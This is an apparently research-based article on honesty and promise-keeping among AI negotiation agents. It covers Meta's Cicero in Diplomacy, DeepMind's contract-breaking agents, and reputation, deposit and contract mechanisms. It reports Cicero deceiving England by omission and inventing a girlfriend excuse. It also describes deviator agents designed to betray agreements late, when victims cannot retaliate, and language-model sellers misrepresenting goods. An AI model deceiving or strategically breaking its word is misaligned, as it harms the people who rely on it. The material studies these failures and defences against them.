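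There is more direct evidence that talking helped Cicero coordinate. Bakhtin and colleagues compared the orders Cicero gave in league games with those it would have given at the start of each turn, before any messages. They counted how often one player supported another's attack and the attack took place. This happened 2.1 times per game with the start-of-turn orders and 2.6 times with the orders given after talks. Human players in the same games managed 3.5. Wongkamjan and colleagues likewise concluded in 2024 that Cicero could win most of its games without having mastered communication, and they named consistency between words and actions as one requirement for mastery.

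## Was Cicero honest?

In Meta's paper, Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful". Mike Lewis, a co-author, went further on Twitter in 2022, writing that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" and that all its messages matched what it planned to do at the time. He added, "However, sometimes it changes its mind". *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, a December 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes both parts of Lewis's remark, as well as the phrase "fundamentally honest and fundamentally collaborative" from Meta's promotional video.

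The team defended Cicero in similar terms when it answered questions on Reddit that month. One member, writing from the account MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero does not always follow through on what it has discussed, because it may change its mind, but that it "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy champion on the team, added that Cicero had only "lied" by accident.

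The team also presented honesty as a way to win. In Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie*, Goff says that Cicero played better when it didn't lie, even if that meant telling a player it was about to attack them. Goff also says it learned not to volunteer information but usually answered direct questions honestly. Goff gave no figures, and the simulations in the Cicero paper showed no gain in score from controlling the messages. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes another co-author, Adam Lerer, as saying that the team abandoned deception partly because Cicero "wasn't very good at reasoning about the long-term cost of lying".

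The most direct evidence that Cicero was "largely honest" is the test of the filter that rejects messages contradicting Cicero's plan. About 2% of the messages in that test contradicted the plan, and the filter caught about two thirds of those. If the test was representative, roughly 1% of the messages Cicero sent contradicted its plan at the time. That fits "largely honest" for what Cicero said about its own moves, but the test didn't measure what Cicero left out.

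### The promise about the North Sea

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined game transcripts that Meta had released and concluded that Cicero was "an expert liar". They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than saying what is true. An AI system can meet this definition without having beliefs or goals.

They count a commitment as honest only if the speaker means it when making it and then keeps it. Keeping a commitment is a matter of reliability rather than honesty. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a later LessWrong post critical of both sides, objects that this standard would make a change of plan dishonest even when the speaker gives fair warning.

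The most serious charge is premeditated deception, which Park and colleagues base on a game in which Cicero played France. By their account, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed the promise, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind cannot explain this, because Cicero planned the betrayal with Germany before it made the promise.

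The order of the messages would be strong evidence against a human player, but it is weaker evidence against Cicero because Cicero recalculated its plan every time it sent or received a message. It could have discussed an invasion with Germany, switched to a plan that supported England, promised that support, and switched back. *We need to talk about Cicero* also gives a different account of the opening, in which Cicero began by asking Germany which of them should advance on the North Sea. That question does not show that Cicero had already decided to invade.

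The promise could also have come about in other ways. In fast games, Cicero's conversations with different players ran on separate machines, so its messages to England and Germany may have been based on different plans. If the promise was about a later turn, the planner had not chosen the moves behind it, because Cicero took its future moves from a model that imitates people.

Another possible explanation, and the closest to a lie, is that the message contradicted the plan and the filter missed it. The value filter would have made the problem worse because it gives higher scores to messages that help Cicero's planned action succeed. If Cicero was planning an attack, a false promise that made England lower its guard would have scored well.

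A sincere promise can also create the temptation to break it. In a made-up example, France's expected share of the final score is 0.22 if it supports England. If it attacks, the share is 0.30 when England is unguarded and 0.15 when England is guarded. At first, Cicero thinks there is a 70% chance that England will guard against an attack. Attacking is then worth

$$0.3 \times 0.30 + 0.7 \times 0.15 = 0.195,$$

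which is less than 0.22. Cicero plans to support England and truthfully says so. England sends a trusting reply, and Cicero lowers its estimate that England will be on guard to 30%. Attacking is now worth

$$0.7 \times 0.30 + 0.3 \times 0.15 = 0.255.$$

Cicero therefore switches to the attack. Even if its imitation model gives a 90% chance that a human would keep the promise, that adds less than 0.01 in favour of keeping it. Every message matches the plan behind it, but the promise still leaves England exposed. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes the commentator Gwern's general point that a system built from honest components can still act deceptively.

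The transcript does not establish that Cicero planned the betrayal before it made the promise, but it does show Cicero deceiving England by omission. In its last message to Germany, Cicero wrote, "England thinks I'm supporting him". The language model could see Cicero's conversations with every player, which is presumably how it could describe England's mistaken belief. By then Cicero was urging Germany to attack, and England still believed the promise. Even if Cicero had changed its mind after making the promise, it was now leaving England with a materially false picture by withholding information.

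*We need to talk about Cicero* accepts that Cicero could technically have changed its plan between messages, but calls this an absurd way to think about deception, since England suffers either way. That is a fair judgement of how Cicero treated England, but the cause matters a lot for fixing the system. A better filter could stop messages that contradict the current plan, but it wouldn't stop the planner from repeatedly abandoning its promises. To fix that, Cicero would need to give its promises more weight when planning or warn the other player.

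### Broken deals and an invented girlfriend

In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, which both sides would keep their units out of. Soon afterwards, it proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, Cicero played Austria, made a non-aggression agreement with Russia and then attacked it. Cicero clearly broke both commitments, but it may have changed its plans after making them. Park and colleagues offer no evidence that it was insincere when it agreed to either deal.

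It is unclear whether Cicero could have been fully sincere about such deals, because a demilitarised zone is meant to last several turns and Cicero had decided its moves only for the current one.

Cicero's explanations of its behaviour were even less grounded in its planning. When Russia asked why it had attacked, Cicero replied that it had thought Russia "would take the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then betray Austria. The planner may have predicted a Russian attack, but it passed the language model a set of orders, not the reasons for them. Bakhtin and colleagues list explaining its actions among the things that this design could not control well. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* describes a similar case. Cicero, playing Turkey, said that it was moving a fleet into the Black Sea to support another player's attack on Romania, although it was already supporting that attack from Bulgaria.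 Cicero was honest about the move, but the reason it gave was probably wrong.

In the last of Park and colleagues' examples, Cicero's servers went down for ten minutes. When it came back, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero falsely answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Lewis's remark doesn't cover this message, which was not about a plan or an action in the game. The language model had no information about the outage, and it produced the kind of excuse a person might give.

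Park and colleagues suggest that the excuse may have helped Cicero by making the player trust it as a fellow human. That is possible, but Meta was responsible for most of that false impression. Bakhtin and colleagues did not tell the league's players that they were facing a program, because they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human and expected players to treat a known program differently. They told everyone after the study ended.

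### Measuring promises over whole games

Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded 24 complete games and measured how often Cicero and human players broke their word. They recruited people from Diplomacy forums and paid them each at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero took the other seats. Across all the games, people filled 69 seats and Cicero filled 99. Players usually had ten minutes per turn, twice as long as in Meta's league. The human players knew that at least one opponent was a program, but not which.

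The researchers recorded everyone's planned moves before each round of talks. They also asked people to label each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and each message they received as true or a lie. People wrote 7,395 of the 27,665 messages in the games.

To compare messages with moves, Wongkamjan and colleagues trained a parser that turns English into a structured description of who intends to do what. They started with 8,878 hand-annotated utterances from earlier human games. About half contained no intended move, and only 598 contained all the information needed to identify one. Players tend to leave out what the other person can see on the map. Training and other improvements raised the parser's score for matching human annotations from 22.8 to 66.6 out of 100.

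With the parser's output, they could automate the test for a broken commitment, in which player $i$ promises an action $m$ that is missing from player $i$'s final orders $F_i$:

$$\text{broken commitment} \iff m \notin F_i$$

Saying yes to someone else's proposal counts as a promise.

The test for persuasion also uses $P_j$, the orders that the listener, player $j$, was planning before the talks. Here $m$ is an action that someone suggests to player $j$:

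$$\text{persuasion} \iff m \in F_j \ \text{ and } \ m \notin P_j$$

The formula does not check whether the suggestion was the reason for the change.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments detected | Share of messages | Successful persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.57% | 7.0% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
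| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 21.1% |

### Did Cicero break fewer promises than people?

Per message, Cicero broke its commitments to people about half as often as people broke theirs to each other. This comparison makes Cicero look better than it should, because Cicero wrote more messages and many messages contain no promise. The raw counts from pairings of a person with Cicero are a useful check, since both sides are equally represented. In those pairings, the detector found 53 broken commitments by Cicero and 63 by people, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

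The detector also makes many mistakes. Wongkamjan and colleagues checked it on 4,792 messages that experts had labelled. It correctly flagged 20, raised 19 false alarms and missed 8, which gives a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.71. To estimate the true rate from a detected rate, multiply by precision to remove the false alarms and divide by recall to add back the misses:

$$0.76\% \times \frac{0.51}{0.71} \approx 0.55\%$$

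After the same correction, the rate is about 0.9% for people's messages to Cicero and 1.1% for their messages to each other. The correction scales every rate by the same factor, so it cannot change the ranking.

This comparison assumes that the detector makes the same kinds of errors on everyone's messages, which is doubtful. The parser sometimes invents a move when a player gives a short reply such as "Sure." In one case, a person playing Italy agreed to retreat from Serbia if another unit forced it out. The parser read this as a promise to move to Serbia, and the detector reported a broken commitment. If people write more of these short or conditional replies than Cicero does, the detector will raise more false alarms about people. If its precision on people's messages to Cicero were 0.35, with the same recall, their corrected rate would be about 0.6%, almost the same as Cicero's. The check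 covered only 39 flagged messages, so a precision that low for one group is quite possible.

The bias could also be in the opposite direction. People often lie about relationships, for example by agreeing to an alliance they don't intend to honour. The detector looks only for specific moves, so it misses these lies.

The expert labels are not very reliable either. The experts judged whether a message was a lie, which is not the same as whether it broke a commitment. In a separate check on four games, players marked 75 of their own messages as lies, and the experts recognised only 3 of them. The corrected figure of 0.55% is therefore a rough estimate of how often experts would find fault with Cicero's messages, not a measured rate of lying.

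Some human players broke agreements in ways that look just like Cicero's changes of mind. For example, Germany asked a human playing France to keep Burgundy clear. The player answered, "Yes, we can do that", marked the message as true, and later moved into Burgundy. If that label was accurate, the player was honest but unreliable, which is how Meta's researchers described Cicero.

### Lies and suspicion

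People marked 318 of their messages as lies, 273 to Cicero and 45 to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all human messages, but people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other. About 5.3% of the messages they sent to Cicero were marked as lies, compared with about 2.0% of those they sent to each other. The rate was therefore still higher for Cicero, but less than three times as high rather than six. Wongkamjan and colleagues think players expected Cicero not to hold grudges.

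There is no matching figure for Cicero's lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues used Cicero's logged plans to measure persuasion, but did not report whether each promise matched the plan when Cicero made it. Their comparison of Cicero with people is more about reliability than honesty.

Human players labelled 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. In 45% of responses to a survey after the games, players agreed that the human players communicated transparently, and in 17% they agreed that the AI players did. These opinions are weak evidence of how honest Cicero was, because players were poor at detecting lies. In messages between people, they identified only 5 of the 45 lies, and 157 of their 162 accusations were wrong.

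Players may also have distrusted Cicero because they guessed it was a program. They could identify it fairly well by the end of a game, with an average F-score of 0.81 (a combination of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect). Odd or repetitive messages could have made Cicero seem both artificial and dishonest.

### Persuasion and winning

Both Cicero and people tried to persuade someone in about 8% of their messages. When the target was human, Cicero succeeded half as often as people did. The detector is more accurate at detecting persuasion, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72. Jonathan May, a co-author of the study, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous".

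This counts against Park and colleagues' picture of Cicero as an expert manipulator, though other factors may have lowered its score. Players who recognised Cicero may have ignored its advice. Cicero also tended to suggest moves that the other player was likely to make anyway, and a suggestion that matches the listener's existing plan cannot count as successful persuasion. The formula also does not distinguish good advice from tricks, so a low score does not show that Cicero was honest.

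Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 59% of the seats, so it would have won about 14 if every seat had an equal chance. To see how much talking helped Cicero, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 more games with seven copies of Cicero in each. Three copies could send messages and four played in silence. The talkers used ordinary English in a third of the games, could send only messages about game actions in another third, and sent random messages from old human games in the rest.

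The content of the messages made little difference. The best condition, messages about game actions only, gained 0.2 more supply centers per player than random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Since meaningful messages seem to add so little, clever lies are unlikely to explain Cicero's strength in these games. The result applies less well to games with people, who may leave a border undefended because they believe a promise. Park and colleagues say that repeated deception helped Cicero win the game in which it betrayed England, which could be true of one game even if talk adds little on average.

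### What transcripts and averages can show

The North Sea exchange exposes a weakness that an average would hide. It shows that Cicero could make a promise, act against it, and describe the victim's mistaken belief to someone else without correcting it. The exchange does not refute Lewis's claim about intentional backstabbing, because the messages don't reveal what Cicero was planning when it made the promise.

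Selected transcripts also cannot show how common a behaviour is. Park and colleagues write that Cicero "systematically" betrayed its allies, but they do not count the promises it kept. Cicero sent 5,277 messages in Meta's league. If it broke commitments there at the corrected rate of 0.55%, there would be about 29 cases. A critic could therefore collect many striking examples from an agent that broke its word no more often than people do.

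An average rate of broken promises gives the same weight to a minor change of orders as to a betrayal that decides the game. Cicero could keep hundreds of small promises, break the few that mattered most, and still have a low rate. The average also counts lies together with later changes of plan, and Meta's defence depends on separating the two.

The evidence suggests that Cicero was usually honest about its next move and roughly as reliable as the people it played against. But it did not tell allies when a promise no longer held, as a fuller standard of honesty would require. To test the claim that it never intentionally lied, researchers would need to compare each promise with Cicero's plan when it made the promise. Wongkamjan and colleagues' logs of Cicero's plans may be detailed enough for this, at least for promises about the current turn.

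## What makes agents keep agreements that nobody enforces?

Cicero's planner had almost no incentive to keep promises, because its value function did not account for the extra hostility that breaking one might cause. Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind studied what happens when betrayed partners retaliate. Their agents play Diplomacy with a policy and a value function, as Cicero does, but use no language model. The agents exchange formal contracts, so a program can check every promise against the orders without interpreting natural language.

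### Contracts as restrictions

A contract between players $i$ and $j$ is a pair of sets, $D = (R_i, R_j)$, where $R_i$ contains the actions that the contract allows player $i$ next turn. A peace contract with Austria leaves Italy many possible combinations of orders, while a contract that specifies Italy's exact orders leaves it only one.

An agent that keeps its contracts gives every forbidden action a probability of zero and scales up the rest:

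$$\pi_i^{R_i}(s, a) = \frac{\pi_i(s, a)}{\sum_{a' \in R_i} \pi_i(s, a')} \quad \text{for } a \in R_i$$

If Italy's policy gave 40% probability to attacks on Austria and 15% to holding still, a peace agreement that ruled out those attacks would raise the probability of holding to 15/60, or 25%.

Kramár and colleagues gave their agents two ways to reach such deals. Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, players can propose only a peace contract, which takes effect if both players propose it. A player can be at peace with several neighbours at once and must then choose an action that all its contracts allow. Under the Propose-Choose protocol, a contract fixes both sides' complete orders for the turn. Each player can have only one such contract, so a greedy offer is likely to lose to a better one from another player.

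### How the agents find a deal

To decide whether to propose a peace contract, an agent samples what everyone might do next turn and averages the value of the resulting positions. It then replaces only the sampled moves that would break the peace and averages again. If its own average value is higher with peace, it proposes the contract. Because the other moves stay the same, the difference comes mostly from the contract rather than from sampling luck.

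Exact orders are harder because there are far too many possible pairs to check. The agent samples plausible orders for itself and its partner and keeps the ones that do best on a weighted mix of both players' values. It then combines each of its own shortlisted orders with each of its partner's and scores the pairs with the Nash bargaining rule from game theory:

$$\text{score} = (d_i - d_i^0)^+ \,(d_j - d_j^0)^+$$

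Here $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the two players' values under the deal, and $d_i^0$ and $d_j^0$ are their values without it. The plus signs mean that a loss counts as zero, so a deal that makes either side worse off scores zero.

Suppose that Italy and France each have a 0.10 chance of winning without a deal. One deal would give Italy 0.18 and France 0.11, and another would give them 0.14 each. The scores are

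$$0.08 \times 0.01 = 0.0008 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.04 \times 0.04 = 0.0016.$$

The second deal wins even though its total gain is smaller (0.08 versus 0.09). Multiplying the gains favours deals that both sides have a reason to accept, which matters when either side can refuse.

The result depends on the no-deal values, which are hard to estimate because a player who turns down one partner may find another. The agents therefore simulate everyone else's bargaining too. They assume that each pair would settle on its best-scoring deal, update each player's no-deal value to reflect what it could get from its best alternative partner, and repeat. If Italy could get 0.13 by dealing with Austria instead, and France has no better alternative, the two scores become $0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.0005$ and $0.01 \times 0.04 = 0.0004$, so the lopsided deal now wins.

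When nobody could break a contract, deals on exact orders gave the negotiators their largest advantage over silent agents, the factor of 2.49 mentioned earlier. Peace contracts gave an advantage of up to 56%. With both kinds of deal, each negotiator gained more when the game had more negotiators.

### The profit from breaking a contract

Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their contracts. A "Simple Deviator" signs the same contracts as everyone else and then picks its orders as if it had signed nothing. A "Conditional Deviator" assumes its partner will keep the contract, looks for the best action given that assumption, and breaks the contract whenever it expects to do better by breaking it.

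The contract helps the Conditional Deviator because it reveals what the partner will do. If Austria has agreed not to attack Italy this turn, Italy can leave its border unguarded and send the armies that would have defended it into Austria. Against agents that always kept their contracts, even the Simple Deviators had a clear advantage, and the Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often.

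One response is to stop dealing with anyone who breaks a contract. Agents that did this for the rest of the game removed much of the deviators' advantage, and sometimes all of it. Other agents went further and tried to hurt the player who had betrayed them. After player $j$ breaks a contract with it, a "Sanctioning Agent" $i$ stops maximising its own value $V_i$ and maximises

$$V_i - \alpha V_j, \qquad \alpha = 1.$$

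Suppose France has betrayed Germany. One set of orders would give Germany a 12% chance of winning and France 25%. Another would give Germany 10% and France 15%. Germany would normally choose the first, but it now subtracts France's chance from its own. The first set scores $0.12 - 0.25 = -0.13$ and the second $0.10 - 0.15 = -0.05$, so Germany chooses the second, giving up two percentage points to lower France's chance by ten. When most players in a game were Sanctioning Agents, the Conditional Deviators won less often than the Sanctioning Agents did.

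### A deviator that waits

A Conditional Deviator is easy to punish because it breaks contracts for even a slight gain, often early in the game. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a Learned Deviator, which keeps every contract until the immediate gain from breaking one rises above a threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate falls below another. From then on, it acts like a Conditional Deviator. The researchers searched for the best pair of thresholds by running more than 40,000 games for each pair, with one deviator against six Sanctioning Agents.

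| Best Learned Deviator | Peace contracts | Contracts on exact orders |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Advantage in wins over each Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn of a break | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a break | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won after a break | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The overall advantage is very small. If every game had one winner, an advantage of 1.7% would mean winning about 14.5% of games, compared with 14.25% for each Sanctioning Agent. The much higher 53% win rate doesn't measure how much the betrayals helped. The agent breaks its contracts when the gain is large and its victims are weak, so it might have won many of those games anyway.

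The experiment shows that an agent with no preference for honesty can keep nearly all its agreements if it would lose enough by breaking them. Kramár and colleagues note that people playing Diplomacy sometimes also keep their promises until one crucial betrayal late in the game.

### Why punishment is not fully stable

Punishing a traitor doesn't undo the betrayal. In the example above, Germany loses two percentage points by punishing France, while every other player benefits from a weaker France without losing anything. Each player would therefore prefer that someone else do the punishing. Sanctioning Agents could also gain by occasionally betraying others. Kramár and colleagues examined how a population of these agents might change as its members learned. They found that it was only close to an equilibrium, so an agent could still gain a little by changing its behaviour. If enough agents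 did so, cooperation could gradually erode.

Punishment also loses its force as the end of the game approaches. A simple repeated game shows why. Two players get 2 points each per round if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat, and a player who cheats a cooperator gets 3. Each will cooperate until the other cheats and never again after that. If there is always an 80% chance of another round, a player who keeps cooperating can expect

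$$\frac{2}{1 - 0.8} = 10 \text{ points, and one who cheats now} \quad 3 + \frac{0.8 \times 1}{1 - 0.8} = 7.$$

If the chance of another round is only 40%, cooperating is worth about 3.3 points and cheating about 3.7. Similarly, the Learned Deviator breaks its agreements in Diplomacy when its victims have too little time or too few units left to punish it.

*AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) suggests that agents may need to meet again in later games, or have reputations that follow them, to keep cooperation from eroding.

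### What a 99.8% record can hide

As with Cicero, an average can hide a single important betrayal. An agent that makes 100 contracts in each game and keeps 99.8% of them breaks one every five games on average. The other 499 may be weak evidence of its reliability, since an agent has no reason to break a contract that requires only moves it would have made anyway.

A more informative figure is the share of contracts an agent keeps when it would gain by breaking them. The Learned Deviator is designed to break a contract whenever the gain is above one threshold and the risk of retaliation is below another. It therefore keeps no contracts in those situations, when its partners most need it to be reliable, even though it keeps 99.8% overall.

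An evaluator with access to an agent's value function can estimate the agent's temptation to break a contract directly, by subtracting the value of the best action that keeps the contract from the value of the best action overall. The evaluator could then report how often the agent keeps its contracts at each level of temptation, and how much each broken contract harms the victim. The records of Cicero's broken promises in the previous section include neither figure.

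### Sanctions when the promises are in English

To punish a broken promise fairly, an agent has to know what its partner promised and what the partner did. In Diplomacy, everyone can see what each player did once the orders are revealed. A formal contract makes the promise just as clear, but when players negotiate in ordinary language, the agent has to work out what was promised and will sometimes get it wrong.

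The detector that Wongkamjan and colleagues built for broken commitments gives a rough idea of the consequences. Its 19 false alarms amount to about 0.4% of the messages that experts considered fine, which is a low rate for a single message. But if the errors are independent, an honest player who sends 100 messages in a game has about a one in three chance of being falsely accused at least once:

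$$1 - (1 - 0.004)^{100} \approx 0.33$$

A Sanctioning Agent punishes a player it believes has broken an agreement until the game ends, so one false alarm would turn it against an honest ally. To avoid this, it would need to ask for an explanation first or react less severely to a single suspected violation.

Another solution is to let agents negotiate freely but make them write the final agreement in a form that is easy to check. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, did this with language models that played a supplier and a customer. The models could add any clauses but had to state the prices, deliveries and payments explicitly. A separate language model then translated each contract into formal constraints. A manual check of the final agreements found no translation errors. The translation probably worked so well because the agreements covered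 countable goods and scheduled payments. A promise such as "I'll back you in the south" would be much harder to translate.

Nobody enforced these contracts either. Telling the models that they would deal with each other again reduced breaches, which fits the theory of repeated games, but it also tended to reduce their profits.

### Reputation

Reputation lets agents punish a cheater even if they were not its victims, because they may already know how it treated earlier partners. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared reputation with other ways of supporting cooperation. Six language models played four simple games in which each player does better by cheating, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if all cheat. The scores below run from 0%, when everyone cheats, to 100%, when everyone cooperates.

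| Support | What it requires | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 7% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | A record of the partner's past actions | 59% |
| Reputation | A record of a new partner's actions with others | 32% |
| Extended reputation | The same, plus the records of those other players | 23% |
| Mediation | A third party with a published plan that acts for those who delegate to it | 70% |
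| Contracts | Visible actions and automatic payments that depend on them | 80% |

In theory, all of these supports can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium. The basic form of reputation can do so only in a weaker kind of equilibrium, while the others can do so in the strictest kind that Tewolde and colleagues consider. But everyone cheating is still an equilibrium too, and the theory doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will reach.

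The low score for extended reputation is surprising because the extra information ought to help. If France attacks Italy to punish an earlier betrayal, an observer who doesn't know about the betrayal will think France was the aggressor, and France's reputation will suffer. The models seem to have used the information badly. In the reputation games, they cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. These were games of simple actions, so the results concern cooperation in general, not promises.

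When agents negotiate in free-form language, they can build a reputation for keeping promises only if others have a record of what they promised as well as what they did. Diplomacy players negotiate in private, so if France complains that Italy broke its word, Germany can see Italy's orders but not the conversation, and France may be lying. Digital signatures can solve part of this problem by proving who sent a message and that nobody has changed it since.

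*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested a signed record in a simulated town where language-model agents could rob and assault each other and set fire to buildings. When victims could report crimes from anywhere, the record proved 92% of their reports, compared with 42% for witnesses alone. But the penalties that followed did not change the penalised agents' behaviour, and half of their next crimes came within an hour of game time.

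Sanctions succeeded in Diplomacy, but with very different agents. Kramár and colleagues tuned the Learned Deviator over thousands of games to do well against players that punish broken agreements. The agents in the town all ran on Grok, a family of language models, and had no such tuning. One agent, whose instructions encouraged crime, received 54 of the 57 penalties. Punishment can only deter an agent that considers future consequences, and a prompted language model may not do that well. Hyland-Wood and colleagues helped design the record-keeping system they tested, although they registered their plans in advance and published their data.

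Even a good reputation system works less well on an agent that is about to leave. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on eBay, which found that negative feedback about sellers rose by 44% before they left the site. These sellers no longer needed their reputations, and the Learned Deviator was in a similar position when it stopped needing its allies.

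### Deposits

A deposit works differently because the agent puts up the money in advance and can lose it even in its last deal. In the simulated market of Lei and colleagues, sellers know whether their goods are of high or low quality, while buyers see only the advertised quality until they have paid. A seller can back its claim with a deposit. If the claim is false and a buyer challenges it, the buyer gets the deposit minus a fixed fee. The seller's profit on each item is

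$$\Pi = P(q_{\text{adv}}) - C(q_{\text{true}}) - \delta E(q_{\text{adv}}),$$

where $P$ is the price for the advertised quality, $C$ is the cost of producing the true quality, and $E$ is the deposit. $\delta$ is 1 after a successful challenge and 0 otherwise.

Suppose high-quality goods sell for 10 and cost 6 to produce, and low-quality goods cost 2. An honest seller of high-quality goods earns 4, while a seller who passes off low-quality goods as high-quality earns 8 if nobody challenges the claim. If a dishonest seller loses a deposit of 6 when challenged, and a challenge has probability $c$, the expected profit from lying is $8 - 6c$. Lying therefore earns less than honesty when $c$ is above two thirds. The deposit also has to exceed the fee for challenging, or buyers would have no reason to challenge.

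When GPT-4o played every buyer and seller, sellers misrepresented quality if only their reputation was at stake, and deposits reduced this. The system depends on the buyer being able to learn the truth after the sale and prove it. That is possible for a claim such as "this product is high-quality" in a simulation with two quality levels, but usually not for "I have no better offer", because the buyer may never see the other offers.

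If the parties can't settle the question automatically, someone has to decide who gets the deposit. *SoK* (2026), a security review of commerce between AI agents, describes payment systems in which a third agent inspects the work before releasing the money. The buyer and seller then need to trust each other less, but both have to trust the inspector, which could take bribes or secretly belong to one of them.

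### Enforceable contracts

The most direct solution is to make the agreement impossible to break, or at least to penalise breaches automatically. The enforcer then has to know exactly what the parties agreed. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests different ways of recording an agreement in *CT-Bench*, a board game in which two language models need each other's coloured chips to reach a goal. The models negotiated in ordinary language about which squares each would pay for. In one version, a judge model turned the result into a short piece of structured data, which the game executed once both players had approved it. In another, the judge reread the whole conversation on each turn and decided whether the agreement covered the proposed move.

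On boards where neither player could reach the goal alone, both succeeded 61% of the time without a contract. With structured contracts this rose to 79%, but with natural-language contracts it fell to 46%. Wyse and colleagues report that the judge was highly accurate and that the two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares. Most contracts didn't cover every square the players needed, so they still had to trade during the game. But with natural-language contracts, they proposed fewer than half as many trades, and when they refused one, they usually said the contract made it unnecessary.

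A plausible explanation is that a vague contract let both players believe it covered more than it did, while a list of squares made the gaps easier to see. If so, enforcement requires both an accurate judge and parties who know what they have agreed to. The experiment used older models, and most played each board only once with each kind of contract, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Mediation avoids some of this by giving a third party control of the actions. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) simulated a market in which an agent could accept goods and then fail to deliver its own. Of the eight conditions tested, including one with conversation alone, the best was the one with a mediator that could carry out both halves of a trade for agents who delegated to it. The equivalent in Diplomacy would be France and Italy giving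 their orders to a referee who submits both sets or neither. The referee would need exact orders and the authority to submit them, but wouldn't need to interpret the players' conversation.

The enforcer also has to be honest. Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents in their town among three organisations and let one of them run the central system that checked everyone's actions. When that organisation cheated, the system allowed 71 crimes by the organisation's own agents and upheld all 55 of its false accusations. The same kinds of cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs when every organisation checked the signed record for itself.

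### Commitments that a machine can check

Businesses have begun to connect agents through common standards such as Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents from different organisations find each other, delegate tasks and negotiate. The protocol sets how messages travel but doesn't check whether an offer is valid or a deal is fair. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) proposes adding rules from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to design rules that lead self-interested parties to good outcomes.

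In their framework, each message has a type, such as "offer" or "accept", and fields that a program can read. A checker between the agents blocks any message that breaks a rule. In bargaining, for example, the agents can't claim more than 100% of an item between them or change the deadline. The checker also flags, but doesn't block, some suspicious messages that follow the rules, such as an offer that is worse for the sender than its last one.

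For sealed-bid auctions, the framework adds a cryptographic commitment. The bidder combines its bid with a random number and calculates a hash, a short code that practically nobody can reverse. When the bidder later reveals the bid and the random number, the checker recalculates the hash. If the bidder has changed its bid, the hashes won't match.

Albayaydh and Zhao tested the bargaining rules with two small language models, running 30 trials per condition. Two agents divided two goods that they valued differently, so splitting both evenly achieved only 75% of the best possible total. With free conversation, 90% of the first model's trials and 93% of the second's ended in a recorded deal. Two of the first model's three failures were agreements the software had failed to recognise. With structured messages, every trial ended in a deal. Adding the checker made the results more consistent but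 barely changed the average total, which rose from 76% to 78% of the best possible for one model and fell from 84% to 83% for the other.

The auction results show more clearly that such a checker can't verify whether bids are truthful. The winner paid the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value was always the best strategy. One model bid its true value in all 30 trials and the other in only one, although the item went to the right bidder every time. The checker could confirm that the bids were valid and unchanged, but it couldn't compare them with the true values, which never appeared in the messages.

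There is little evidence yet about agreements among more than two parties. In a third task, three agents had to agree on how to divide five jobs, and they succeeded in 1 of 24 attempts. Albayaydh and Zhao attribute this result to the difficulty of getting three small models to agree on exactly the same plan, and to a flaw in their experiment that gave every condition the same instructions.

Diplomacy players could use a similar commitment. When Italy promises to support France, it could send France a hash of the orders it has written so far, then reveal those orders after the turn. If they included the support but the final orders didn't, Italy would have some evidence that it had changed its mind. The evidence would be weak, since Italy could have written the first orders without meaning to follow them.

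Checks of this kind would not catch the Italy player that misled France with a true but ambiguous message about its army in Tyrolia. Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that their checker cannot detect manipulation in language that follows the rules, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues' system also does not assess whether a permitted message is misleading.

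## Do planners help today's language models reach agreements?

Cicero needed a planner because its language model could imitate negotiators but could not work out which moves were good. Many newer models write out long private reasoning before they answer, so they may be able to plan without a separate planner. In experiments so far, adding a planner to a newer model has sometimes increased the model's share of the gains, but it has not clearly led to more agreements or to better ones for both sides. Nearly all of this evidence comes from two-party negotiations, and many of the models date from 2024 and 2025.

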